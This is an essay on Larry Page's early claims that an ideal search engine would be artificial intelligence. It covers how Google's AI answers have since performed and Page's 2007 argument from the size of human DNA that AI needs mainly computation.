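# Larry Page's early forecasts of Google as an AI company, 2000–2007

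## What Page said about Google and artificial intelligence, 2000–2006

Larry Page is an American computer scientist who founded the web search company Google with Sergey Brin in 1998. Several times between 2000 and 2007, he told interviewers and audiences that a perfect search engine would be artificial intelligence (AI), and that Google was working towards one. He used the term to mean a system that understands any question and returns exactly the right answer, and he offered no stricter test. His remarks up to 2006 are short, and he made most of them in reply to questions about the company's future. He said almost nothing about how such a system would work until a lecture in February 2007.

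Page was familiar with AI from childhood. His father, Carl Victor Page, was a professor at Michigan State University who taught computer science and AI, and his mother taught programming there, according to *Larry Page*, a profile by the Academy of Achievement, an American non-profit. Page earned a degree in computer engineering at the University of Michigan, then went to Stanford for a doctorate. There he met Brin, a fellow student who worked on data mining, the search for patterns in large amounts of data.

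### Google's search engine in 2000

Early search engines returned pages containing the words a user typed and ranked them by how often those words occurred. A search for "Stanford" could therefore list the university's own site below pages that mentioned it in passing. In their 1998 paper on Google, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page complained that keyword matching returned too many poor results. They reported that, as of November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own search page in the top ten results for its own name.

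Page's remedy used the links between web pages. In late 1995 he began collecting them, not quite knowing what he would do with them, and then reversed them to find which pages linked to a given page. About 10,000 pages linked to Stanford's home page, but he could show a user only ten, so he needed a way to rank them. According to the Internet History Podcast, the model for this ranking was academic citation, since scholars treat a heavily cited paper as authoritative and a link is a kind of citation. The resulting method, PageRank, scores a web page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it.

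That definition looks circular, since every score depends on other scores. The calculation gets round the difficulty by repetition. Take four web pages, W, X, Y and Z, and give each a quarter of the total score. In every round each page divides its whole score equally among the pages it links to, and its new score is whatever arrives from the others. Suppose W links to X and Y, while X, Y and Z have one outgoing link each. In the first round Y receives half of W's quarter and the whole of X's and Z's, which makes five eighths. W receives Y's quarter, X receives an eighth, and Z receives nothing. After enough rounds the scores settle:

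| Web page | Links to | Receives links from | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | X and Y | Y | 0.4 |
| X | Y | W | 0.2 |
| Y | W | W, X and Z | 0.4 |
| Z | Y | none | 0 |

W and X have one incoming link each, so a plain count would tie them. W ends with twice X's score because Y passes all of its high score to W, while W passes only half of its score to X. Brin and Page's published method also gives every page a small fixed amount, so a page like Z does not stay at zero.

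PageRank combines the judgments people made when they chose what to link to, without analyzing what a page means. In an interview with McGarvey (2000), *Search Us, Says Google*, Brin conceded that PageRank measured the relative value of a page well, but not necessarily whether the page was what the user was looking for. McGarvey also brought up a well-known embarrassment, in which a search for what was "more evil than Satan" had led to Microsoft's home page. This happened because Google took account of the words other sites used about a page, and many sites called Microsoft evil. Google's program had only words and links to go on, so it could not see the joke as a human librarian would have.

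By autumn 2000, Google was running this system on about 6,000 computers, over an index of more than a billion web pages, and answering 40 million queries a day.

### The 2000 interview

In October 2000 Page and Brin, then 27, went to London as student delegates to a meeting of the Academy of Achievement and recorded an interview there. The interviewer asked Page where he would go next and what he saw himself doing in 10 or 20 years. Page replied that artificial intelligence "would be the ultimate version of Google".

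Page reasoned that the ultimate search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted. Since almost everything is on the web, the engine could answer any question, and a machine that can do that is "obviously artificial intelligence". The weak step in 2000 was the claim that almost everything is on the web, because a great deal of what people knew was on no web page. Google's index was also incomplete. In the same interview Page put the web at two billion nodes (pages), about twice the number that he and Brin were claiming for the index.

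Page immediately added, "We're nowhere near doing that now," but said Google could "get incrementally closer" and that this was "basically what we work on". The question was about his own plans for 2010 to 2020, and he gave no date for the machine.

The wording varies slightly between versions. The Academy of Achievement now publishes an abridged text. Nathan Wailes copied an older, longer one into a set of study notes, *Larry & Sergey (Google)*. In that version, Page's answer begins "I think Google is great because, basically" and later turns to his interest in transport and sustainable energy. The sentence about the ultimate version of Google was the second half of a remark on why he liked the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was ‘nowhere near’ the ultimate search*, quotes the video as "If we had the ultimate search engine", but the Academy prints "So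 we have the ultimate search engine", which could be misread as a boast. Page surely meant the conditional. These differences don't change the substance, and because the 2000 interview was recorded, it is the best attested of the early remarks.

Page gave the same description that autumn without using the term AI. He told McGarvey that Google was "on a quest to build the ultimate search engine", a smart tool that would understand what the user wanted and all the information on the web. He said Google had a research group of six people, who worked on projects that were a year away and might fail. When McGarvey asked what would bring the company closer to its goal, Page talked about a bigger index and more languages, the latest being Chinese and Korean.

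### The remarks of 2002

On 1 May 2002 Page spoke to students at Stanford with Eric Schmidt, who had become Google's chief executive the year before. The company now had almost 400 employees and handled over 150 million searches a day, according to Stanford eCorner's *Google History* (2002). Page explained that its mission, to organise the world's information, meant that Google "would basically understand everything in the world". He added that "we do not quite do this yet" and that the company would not run out of things to do anytime soon, according to the transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Google Mission* (2002). The phrase "not quite" reads more naturally as dry understatement to a room of engineering students than as a claim of large progress since his "nowhere near" in 2000.

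Someone then asked whether Google would always be a search engine. The reply is garbled in Stanford eCorner's transcript, *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002). In it, the speaker says that the mission will take a little while "since I had it complete", and then that this means "our official intelligence". These phrases would make sense if the speaker had called the mission "AI-complete" and explained that "AI" meant "artificial intelligence".

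"AI-complete" is computer scientists' slang for a problem so hard that solving it would require general artificial intelligence. They modelled the term on the "complete" problems of complexity theory, where an efficient method for one problem would yield an efficient method for every problem in the same class. If search is AI-complete, nobody can perfect it without having achieved AI. The rest of the reply in the transcript fits this reading, describing search as being able to answer any question, "which means you can do basically anything".

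Who was speaking is less certain. The Stanford library's record of the film (Schmidt and Page 2002) lists both men without identifying who spoke which lines. The opening refers to "the mission I laid out for you", and Page had laid out the mission, so the AI-complete remark is probably his. The later lines could be either man's. It would be unwise to rely much on the exact words, but the idea is the same one Page had expressed in London, with a stronger claim about how hard the problem was.

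By then, Page's description of a perfect search engine was settled enough for Brin to repeat it. When the magazine Red Herring asked Brin that summer what such a search engine would look like, he said it would be the mind of God and added, "Larry says it would know exactly what you want". The quotation comes from *The mind of God*, a blog post of 28 July (Willison, 2002).

American television carried the clearest statement of the year. On 29 November 2002, the day after Thanksgiving, The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer broadcast a report on Google's success. Page described an engine that would understand exactly what a user wanted and give back the right thing, and explained that "in computer science we call that artificial intelligence". Then came the hedge: "we're a long ways from having smart computers." Brin was more sanguine in the same report. He compared the ultimate search engine to HAL,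 the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which could piece information together and reason about it, and he thought Google had come "a part of the way there". (He hoped to leave out the bug that made HAL kill the crew.)

By the time of that broadcast, Google's index had grown to some three billion pages, about three times its size in 2000, and its traffic had nearly quadrupled. Page's estimate of how far Google was from AI had hardly changed. This suggests that he did not think a larger index would get Google most of the way there, despite what he had told McGarvey about next steps.

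Page's most quotable remark of the period is also the most weakly sourced. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine Wired, went to a small party for Google "around 2002" and asked Page why the company was offering free web search when so many others already did. "Oh, we're really making an AI," Page answered. Kelly published the story in Wired in 2014, and Afflictor's *Oh, We’re Really Making An AI* reprints the passage. Kelly was writing about twelve years after the conversation, could date it only roughly, and used it to argue that Google was using search to improve its AI rather than AI to improve its search. The reply is consistent with everything Page said in public about the company's aim. But it is the only remark in the series that describes Google as already making an AI, and it is unqualified, while on the NewsHour at about the same time Page said smart computers were a long way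 off. Page may have spoken more bluntly at the party, or Kelly may have forgotten a qualification. The anecdote is decent evidence that Page wanted to build an AI, but it doesn't reliably show how close he thought Google was.

### Zeitgeist Europe, May 2006

By 2006 Google was a public company, and it ended that year with over 10,000 employees and annual revenues well above $10 billion. In May, at Google's Zeitgeist conference in London, Page complained that people assumed Google was done with search. "We're probably only 5 percent of the way there," he said. The aim was still an ultimate search engine that could understand anything, and he said "some people could call that artificial intelligence". He also made a new claim, that many of Google's systems "already use learning techniques", meaning they improved from data instead of following only rules a programmer had written. He refused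 to predict when Google would reach the goal.

The writer Nicholas Carr took these words from a blog called Memepunks, which had summarised a video of the event. He quoted the summary in Rough Type's *Inside the Google mind* after failing to get the video to play. A British television report by Channel 4 on the same conference partly supports the summary. The journalist John Battelle quoted that report on his own blog (Battelle, in *When You’re Worth More Than Ten Billion…*), and it has Page saying that the ultimate search engine "would understand everything in the world" and that computer scientists call this artificial intelligence. The definition is therefore secure, but the figure of 5 percent comes from Memepunks alone, and Page did not say what he was measuring or what 100 percent would look like. The figure does show that he still placed Google near the start after six years of very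 fast growth.

### Definition and forecast

These remarks combine a forecast with a definition. The claim that a perfect search engine would be AI is a definition, or close to one, so no later event could refute it, including a failure to build such an engine. One can object that the definition is poor, because a machine might answer every question and still be unable to run a laboratory or complete a project, and many people would therefore not call it intelligent. The 2002 reply at Stanford contains a possible answer, that whoever can answer any question can do basically anything, but neither Page nor Schmidt argued for that claim there.

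Page was not alone in linking search to AI. In *How Search Drove Generative AI*, Battelle (2026) recovered a passage from the manuscript of his book *The Search*, written 22 years earlier. The passage is about how search might lead to an AI that passes the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse so well that people cannot tell it from a human. Page differed in that he ran a search company and could act on the idea.

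The forecast is that Google would work towards such an engine and get steadily closer. Taken literally, it is very safe, since almost any improvement in search would fulfil it. It was also partly a statement of what Page intended to do and had the power to do, which makes it easier to get right than a prediction about other people's inventions. Still, it was a meaningful claim in 2000. Page was betting that search was an unsolved problem and that solving it would eventually take AI, while Google's competitors had spent the late 1990s turning themselves into portals, with email, shopping and music, and had let search stagnate.

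None of the quotations above contains a date, so nobody can call the forecast late on the strength of them. They do contain claims that later events can test:

- A machine could answer any question. People can put questions of every kind to a system and count the right answers, although "exactly what you want" is harder to score when the user is vague or the matter is one of taste.
- The web would supply the knowledge, because almost everything is on it. The test is where successful systems got what they know, and what they needed besides.
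- Google would approach AI in increments, by working on search. This fails, at least in part, if the decisive advances came from outside search or outside Google.
- A system able to answer any question could "do basically anything". Whether skill at answering brings with it skill at carrying out work is something one can observe.

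## Search that answers any question: how the 2000 forecast turned out

In 2000, Page said that the ultimate search engine would understand everything on the Web and exactly what the user wanted, and that it could answer any question "because almost everything is on the Web". At the time, Google answered every query with a list of links. It now writes answers as well, and more than two billion people a month see them. Google has moved a long way towards the engine Page described, though his reason for expecting it to work was only partly right.

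### From links to written answers

The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer used the story of the opera *Carmen* as its sample search in a 2002 report on Google. The user typed a few words, such as "opera Carmen story". Google found the pages in its index that contained those words, ranked them and showed a list in less than half a second. The user then opened pages until one told the story. A rival engine, Ask Jeeves, let people type the whole question, "what is the story of the opera 'Carmen'?", which was unusual enough for the reporter to point out.

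Matching words works badly when a query's meaning depends on a small word or on word order. Google first addressed this by letting programs learn from data which pages suited which queries. In 2015 it disclosed that one such system, RankBrain, was helping to rank results, especially for queries Google had never seen before. In October 2019 it added BERT, an early relative of today's language models. Those models can write answers because they are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. BERT had learned to fill in missing words from the words on both sides of the gap, which made it good at interpreting sentences but not at writing them. Google gave the example of the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The older system gave too little weight to "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil, but with BERT, Google recognized that the traveler was going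 from Brazil to the United States.

All this improved the list, but the user still had to read the pages. In May 2024, eighteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. These are short answers written by Gemini, Google's family of language models, and shown above the links. A year later Google added AI Mode, a separate tab where the user can converse with the search engine. According to Solis in *Google AI Mode’s Query Fan-Out Technique*, it first ran on a custom version of Gemini 2.5. Google moved it to Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that subscribers to the paid plans have been able to use the stronger Gemini 4 Argon in AI Mode since October.

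A user can now ask the whole question about *Carmen*, and Google's guide for website owners describes most of what happens next:

1. The language model interprets the question and works out what information would answer it.
2. It writes several related searches and runs them at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to searches for the best herbicides, for ways to remove weeds without chemicals and for ways to prevent them. For *Carmen* the searches might cover the plot act by act, the main characters and the ending.
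3. Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages for each search from the index.
4. The model draws on those pages to write one answer, with links to pages that are meant to support it.

On a company podcast, Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, described the same process of splitting, retrieving and combining, according to Search Engine Journal.

A user who asks for the plot of *Carmen* gets a paragraph explaining that Don José, a soldier in Seville, deserts the army for Carmen, who leaves him for the bullfighter Escamillo, and that Don José then kills her outside the bullring. The user can then ask why the first audience disliked the opera without naming it again.

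The third step in this process searches the index, as Google's search engine did in 2002. This supports Page's expectation that Google could approach AI incrementally by working on search. But the first, second and fourth steps depend on language models, which better ranking alone would not have produced.

### How many people use it

Google's AI answers quickly gained a large audience. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026 and AI Mode had over 1 billion. The Gemini app, a separate chatbot, passed 1 billion in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Pichai told investors that month that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years and that Google was merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search into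 one product.

All these figures are Google's own counts. The largest, 2.5 billion for AI Overviews, mainly measures exposure, because the overviews appear whether or not the user asked for one. The figures for AI Mode and the Gemini app are better evidence of demand, because people mostly have to choose to open them. Those figures show that a great many people want a machine that answers questions, which Page had assumed in 2000 without much evidence, but they don't measure whether the answers are right.

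### Understanding the Web and the user

Google still cannot reach "everything on the Web" in the literal sense. When Playboy (2004) interviewed Page and Brin shortly before Google went public, the interviewer pointed out that Google had catalogued 4 billion of more than 10 billion web pages and asked whether it could catch up. "We have to," Page replied, adding that more information meant better answers. Google covers only pages its software can access, which excludes most pages behind a password. Some publishers now keep their pages out of the AI answers with a switch described in Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, and their sites get no visitors from those answers.

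Even a complete index wouldn't amount to understanding. Google had indexed billions of pages by 2004 but could not write a summary of the plot of *Carmen*. It can now combine information from several pages and present it in a form that none of them used. Whether that counts as understanding is partly a matter of taste, but Page's test was practical (the engine would "give you the right thing"), and by that test Google has made large progress.

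It is harder to say whether the engine understands "exactly what you wanted". The visa query shows one improvement, and users can now correct a misunderstanding with a follow-up question. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. Google presents this as a sign that people are asking harder questions, and they probably are. But users would not need to write long queries if the engine understood exactly what they wanted. A pupil with an essay due, a singer preparing the title role and someone hoping for tickets might all type "Carmen opera", and those two words don't show which results each of them needs.

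Google's remedy is to look beyond the Web. In May 2026, it announced in *A new era for AI Search* that people in nearly 200 countries and territories could connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, because AI should also "understand your context". This is a sensible step, and it suggests that the 2000 description was incomplete, since what a person wants depends on facts about them, most of which are not on the Web.

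The one prominent review of Page's description from the 2000 interview appeared in Fortune in December 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez concluded that Gemini may be the closest Google has come to it, though Gemini might not yet be able to predict what a user needs. She relied on new features, Google's descriptions of them and benchmark comparisons with Gemini's competitors, and did not examine how often Google's answers were correct.

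### How often the answers are right

The most direct test so far came from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, including models that check other models' claims. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. AI Overviews were correct 85 percent of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91 percent in February 2026, after switching to Gemini 3. These figures come from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

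Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the answers, and the results were much worse. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 answers it could check this way, only 39 percent were correct and supported in every claim, according to Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Another 52 percent were correct but included at least one claim that the cited text did not support. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both models, the share of correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent with Gemini 3, but the share that were also fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent.

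The first result is more reliable than the second. Oumi used a language model to check the answers, and comparing a short answer with a known one is easy even for a model. To check the links, Oumi used its own unreleased software, and a person reviewed the software's results for only 25 of the correct answers. The software compared each claim with the passage Google had linked to, not the whole page, so it would have marked a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on it. The true share of well-supported answers is therefore probably higher than 39 percent. Even so, a reader who follows a link and doesn't find the claim there can't easily check it, and the links are supposed to make a written answer safe to rely on.

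Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and that it contains wrong answers. The first objection is fair, so the 91 percent figure can't be applied to all of Google's searches to estimate a daily number of falsehoods. Most searches are not obscure factual questions, many produce no AI Overview, and ordinary questions may well be easier. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected set of about a quarter of the questions, but Webb points out that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other.

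The Verified set also gives a rough idea of how much searching the Web helps. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model scored 72 percent on that set using only what it had learned in training. AI Overviews, which can search the Web, scored 91 percent on the larger set. The questions and probably the exact models differed, so the 19-point gap is only indicative, but it suggests that retrieving pages still makes answers considerably more accurate.

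Answers about news have looked worse. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because it cited sources badly or not at all. The broadcasters tested the free Gemini assistant, not Google Search, and they collected the answers in the middle of 2025, several models ago. They also have an interest in the results, since the assistants compete with them for readers. Still, Oumi used a different method and found the same weakness in a different Google product, which often cited the wrong sources for correct statements.

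Google's AI answers are right about nine times in ten on hard factual questions that have a single short answer. In 2000 Page described a search engine that would answer "any question" and give "the right thing". The remaining gap is small compared with 2000, when Google did not try to answer questions at all, but it matters a great deal to someone asking about the dose of a medicine.

### Whether almost everything is on the Web

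The Web did not hold almost everything in 2000, and Google's conduct suggests that Page knew it. Within a few years the company was scanning whole libraries so that people could search the text of books, which would have made little sense if almost everything had already been on the Web. Far more is online now, but much of what people know is private, such as medical records and company files, and much has never been written down. For example, a plumber who can diagnose a boiler by its sound may never have put that knowledge into words.

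Much of what is on the Web is also wrong, as Brin said in the Playboy interview. "Joe Blow" could write about neuroscience in a few hours while knowing nothing about it, and Brin would not take the first search result "as God's word" on anything important. Page thought having many sources would solve the problem, because people "can read information from many sources and decide". That was a good answer for a search engine that returned links. When Google's program took a joke about Microsoft literally in 2000, it only put the wrong page at the top of a list. When Google writes the answer, its software reads the sources and makes most of the decisions. Soon after their launch in 2024, AI Overviews included advice to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick, apparently based on an old joke on Reddit.

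So the premise was too strong. It was also unnecessary, because AI systems have begun to answer questions whose answers were not on the Web or anywhere else. In May 2025 Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose computer programs, other software scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. One of its tasks was to find a faster way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers. Since 1969 the best general method that could be extended to larger grids had needed 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. No search engine could have retrieved that method, because nobody had discovered it. AI systems have since settled much harder mathematical questions.

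In 2000, Page imagined a machine that could answer anything because it had access to everything people had written. In mathematics, however, a machine can find an answer that isn't on any page by trying possibilities and checking them. This is a large departure from Page's description, but it doesn't carry over to every subject. Calculation can't reveal what two people said to each other in 1950 if neither left a record.

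The Web mattered in a way Page did not mention in 2000. Language models learn largely from text that people have put online, and Google confirms in its guide for website owners that its search models use public web pages "to learn patterns". The Web has been at least as important for teaching machines to read and write as for answering particular questions. Page was right that it would be the main raw material, though he expected Google to use it for looking up answers.

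### Sending people elsewhere

The change to written answers has reversed one of Page's early principles. In 2004 the Playboy interviewer asked whether Google, with its new email, shopping and news services, was turning into a portal like Yahoo. Page said Google had built its business on the opposite idea and wanted people "out of Google and to the right place as fast as possible". Portals tried to keep their visitors, and most showed their own content above content from elsewhere on the Web. Page called that a conflict of interest and compared it to taking money for search results.

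An AI Overview is text that Google generates and places above links to other people's sites. Unlike a portal's content, it draws on those sites and links to them, but it often leaves the user with no reason to visit them. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 adults in the United States in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to a results page with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26 percent) than after one without (16 percent).

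Pew observed people's ordinary searches and did not assign the summaries at random, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google tends to show them for questions, and someone who asks how tall a mountain is may not want to read a page about it even without a summary. Google rejected the study as unrepresentative. Even so, one would expect a product that answers the question on the spot to have an effect in this direction.

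Google replies with total clicks. In autumn 2025 it told investors that Search sends "billions of clicks to sites every day" (Alphabet, *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025). In July 2026 Pichai put the clicks from AI features alone at billions a week (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). These numbers are compatible with Pew's, because the total can hold steady if people search more but click less often per search. Google has the figures needed to settle the matter, including clicks per search with and without an AI answer, but did not give them on either call.

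Page's aim in 2000 already implied fewer clicks through to other sites, because an engine that gives the user exactly the right thing has no need to send them anywhere. In 2004 the right thing was nearly always a page on somebody else's site, so Page could aim both to give users the right thing and to send them elsewhere. Now Google gives answers itself, but those answers depend on pages that other people write, often in the hope of getting visitors. If enough of them stop writing, or withdraw their pages from the AI answers, Google will have less on the Web to answer from.

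## The 2007 lecture: a short program in DNA and a great deal of computation

Before 2007, Page had described what AI would be but had said hardly anything about what it would take to build. He discussed this on the evening of Friday, 16 February 2007, in a plenary lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in San Francisco. He thought building AI would take a great deal of computation and not much cleverness, and he based this on the size of human DNA.

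### The lecture and its reception

Page spoke for an hour to a packed ballroom at the Hilton, mostly about subjects other than AI. *Google Founder Tells AAAS Scientists They Need to Market Better* (2007) reports that he told the scientists they had "a serious marketing problem" and should spend part of their grants on publicity. He also wanted computers to drive cars, because 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Reuters' *Science needs entrepreneurs, Google founder says* (2007) covered these proposals but left out AI. The Register's *Larry Page unweaves the rainbow his coloured balls* (2007) also left out AI, and gave more space to scientists' scorn for the Boeing airliner that Page and Brin had bought.

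The AI passage became known through the news site CNET, which opened its report with the DNA theory and posted a video clip of about a minute. A week later James Bowery typed out the clip for an online group devoted to the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing text. His is the fullest version (Bowery (2007), in *Google Founder*). In it Page predicts that AI will be "a lot of computation and not so much clever blackboard/whiteboard kind of stuff". His argument has five steps:

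1. A person's DNA, which Page called "your programming", comes to about 600 megabytes when compressed.
2. That is smaller than any modern operating system, such as Linux or Windows.
3. The DNA includes whatever starts up the brain, "by definition".
4. So the brain's program "probably" isn't that complicated.
5. So AI will depend more on the overall amount of computation than on clever algorithms.

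The published versions differ in small ways. Page refers to program "codes" in Bowery's text, but to "the algorithms of the brain" in Modha's *Google and AI* (2007). CNET's reporter wrote that computers could "eventually" approximate those algorithms, a word missing from Bowery's text. CNET also joined two remarks, that people at Google were trying to build AI and that it was "not as far off as people think". In Bowery's text, Page talks about search between the two, and adds that very few people are working on the problem. These differences don't affect the argument, which Page called a theory and a guess.

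Readers immediately disagreed about Page's lecture. In the comments on Battelle's post *Larry Page on AI* (2007), one expected machines of human quality within a decade, another called the idea nonsense, and a third complained that Page had not said which kind of AI he meant. That June, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI? Reasons Why I Doubt It* (2007). He had recently visited Google and talked to its director of research. He understood why people were speculating, but he doubted that Google was secretly creating an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

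### What 600 megabytes measures

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, so each letter takes two bits to store. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives the length of the human genome as about 3 billion base pairs, each equivalent to one letter, while *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives 3.2 billion. At 3.1 billion, the genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Page's figure of 600 megabytes is about 1.5 bits per letter, so he was assuming that compression saves a little under a quarter. That is plausible because much of the genome is repetitive, and his argument would be no weaker if the true figure were 700 megabytes. His comparison with operating systems was less accurate. Windows Vista, which had just gone on sale, took up several gigabytes, but some versions of Linux needed far less than 600 megabytes.

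Others had made similar arguments before Page. In the early 2000s the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, estimated that the genome holds 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, after discarding redundancies such as a sequence that recurs hundreds of thousands of times. The physicist Eric Baum devoted a book to the idea. In his summary of the book, *What is Thought?* (2004), he called the genome "the compact source code" and the brain its executable, the form of a program that a machine runs. He estimated the genome's information at about 10 megabytes. Page's much larger number was the safer choice because he needed only an upper limit.

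The size of the genome limits how much a person can inherit through DNA, and the wiring of an adult brain is far too large to fit. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calculated how much space it would need. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits, so a list of all 10^14 connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A small worm with 302 neurons could store such a list in its DNA. Human DNA must instead contain rules for growing connections, and rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbors" describes a grid of any size. The rest of an adult's wiring comes from chance and experience.

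### The biologists' objection

Within days of the lecture, a trained microbiologist commenting as "oook" on the programmer Dennis Gorelik's post *Larry Page talks about AI* (2007) called Page's argument flawed. DNA is like a recipe, oook wrote, and nobody can tell from a recipe how the cake will taste. Gorelik answered that oook was confusing how complex something is with how hard it is to understand. A program of moderate size can be almost impossible to decipher. Page had proposed only to estimate the size of the program in DNA, not to decipher it.

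The biologist P. Z. Myers made the same objection to Kurzweil in 2010, more forcefully. Kurzweil had calculated that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that "The genome is not the program; it's the data". For him, the program is the organism's development, in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a small protein active in the brain. By Kurzweil's accounting, it amounts to about 12 bytes of code, but understanding it requires knowing how it interacts with three other proteins, which biologists had to discover by experiment.

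Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed using the genome to work out how the brain functions, and that he was answering people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010) was not persuaded. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, he argued that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the process it starts if later interactions add information. He compared this to an Intel chip, where counting the transistors doesn't reveal how much information there is in the games people play on it.

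Myers is right about the finished brain, but Page was talking about the program a brain starts with, and how much the cell contributes to that program is an open question. DNA needs an egg cell to read it and the laws of chemistry to fold its proteins. The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the programming language, but switching languages adds at most the length of a translator. For DNA, the translator would be a simulation of a living cell. The laws of chemistry are compact, so this translator might be fairly short, though hopelessly slow to run. The size of the genome isn't enough to determine whether a program of similar length could do the same job at a useful speed on a computer.

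### Short programs that are hard to find

The last step in Page's argument is the weakest, because a short program can still take a great deal of cleverness to find. PageRank, for example, fits in a few lines of code.

Baum had considered how hard the search might be. He guessed very roughly that evolution ran through 10^35 creatures on the way to human beings, according to Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*. If evolution had simply tried every possible program in order of length, 10^35 attempts would have got no further than programs about 115 bits long, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Baum's DNA program has 80 million bits, so evolution must have searched much more efficiently, by building on partial successes. Baum imagined a method that finds a good program of n bits in n^4 attempts. For 80 million bits that is about 4 × 10^31 attempts, fewer than the 10^35 available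 to evolution. If something like this is true, the computation went into finding the program as well as running it. That supports Page's conclusion about computation, but it undermines the inference that a short program must be easy to find.

Zador's laboratory has since tested how much skill fits into a short description. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues used a small "genomic" network to generate a larger one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to imitate the resulting connections, used it to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle.

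A genomic network of 1,973 numbers generated a network of 636,010 numbers that read 94 percent of handwritten digits correctly before any further training. Ordinary training reached 98 percent. On color photographs of ten kinds of object, a network generated with 92-fold compression got 76 percent right, compared with 89 percent for full training. On a simple video game, the researchers could compress the network about 3,500-fold with almost no loss in performance. The generated networks performed better at the start of training but learned no faster afterwards, and one generated for digits had no advantage on pictures of clothes. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar compression in recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs.

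These are toy tasks, and 3,500 is far below 600,000, but the results show that a short description can encode a working skill. In the digit experiment, finding that description took about 83 passes through the training images, compared with about 20 for ordinary training.

Zador's own conclusion gave Page less support. He argued that animals learn quickly because evolution has already built so much into the rules that wire their brains, and in 2019 he did not think that merely scaling up existing methods would produce the intelligence of a dog or a mouse. He added that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, but larger networks have since proved him wrong on both.

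### The code and the weights of a language model

Language models allow a more direct test of the short-program idea than DNA does. A program that defines and trains a small one takes a few hundred lines, or some tens of kilobytes. Code for the largest models is longer, largely because it must divide the work among thousands of chips. A model's knowledge of French or chemistry comes from training, not from the code. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which take up far more space than the code. A model with 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, over 300 times Page's figure for DNA.

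Page was right on this point, and for a better reason than the one he gave. The comparison with biology is still imperfect. Those few hundred lines rely on large software libraries, much as DNA relies on a cell. Zador also points out that training an artificial network has to accomplish what both evolution and individual learning do in biology, so the weights must correspond to part of what a child inherits as well as to what a person learns.

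### Dividing the credit between computation and algorithms

Google was already counting on computation in 2007. In the discussion under Bowery's transcript, Matt Mahoney explained why brute force might suit the company. To judge whether a sentence makes sense, a program can analyze its grammar and meaning or look for the same words in existing text. Mahoney estimated that a program would rarely find matches longer than about three words in a gigabyte of text, but could match about five in 10,000 gigabytes.

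Google's translation software worked much like this. In June 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google described translation models trained on up to 2 trillion words. The models counted how often sequences of up to five words occurred and used the counts to score how natural each possible translation was. If a sequence had never occurred, they used a shorter one and reduced its score by a fixed factor. The researchers named this rule Stupid Backoff because they had not believed anything so simple could work. With enough text, it did nearly as well as a much more refined method.

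At the time, this was about the best support Page could have had. But counting word sequences is limited because most sequences of ten words never occur, however much text one collects, so a program that counts them can't use something the writer mentioned two sentences earlier. The models that overcame this limit needed different algorithms as well as more computation, and researchers have tried to measure how much each contributed.

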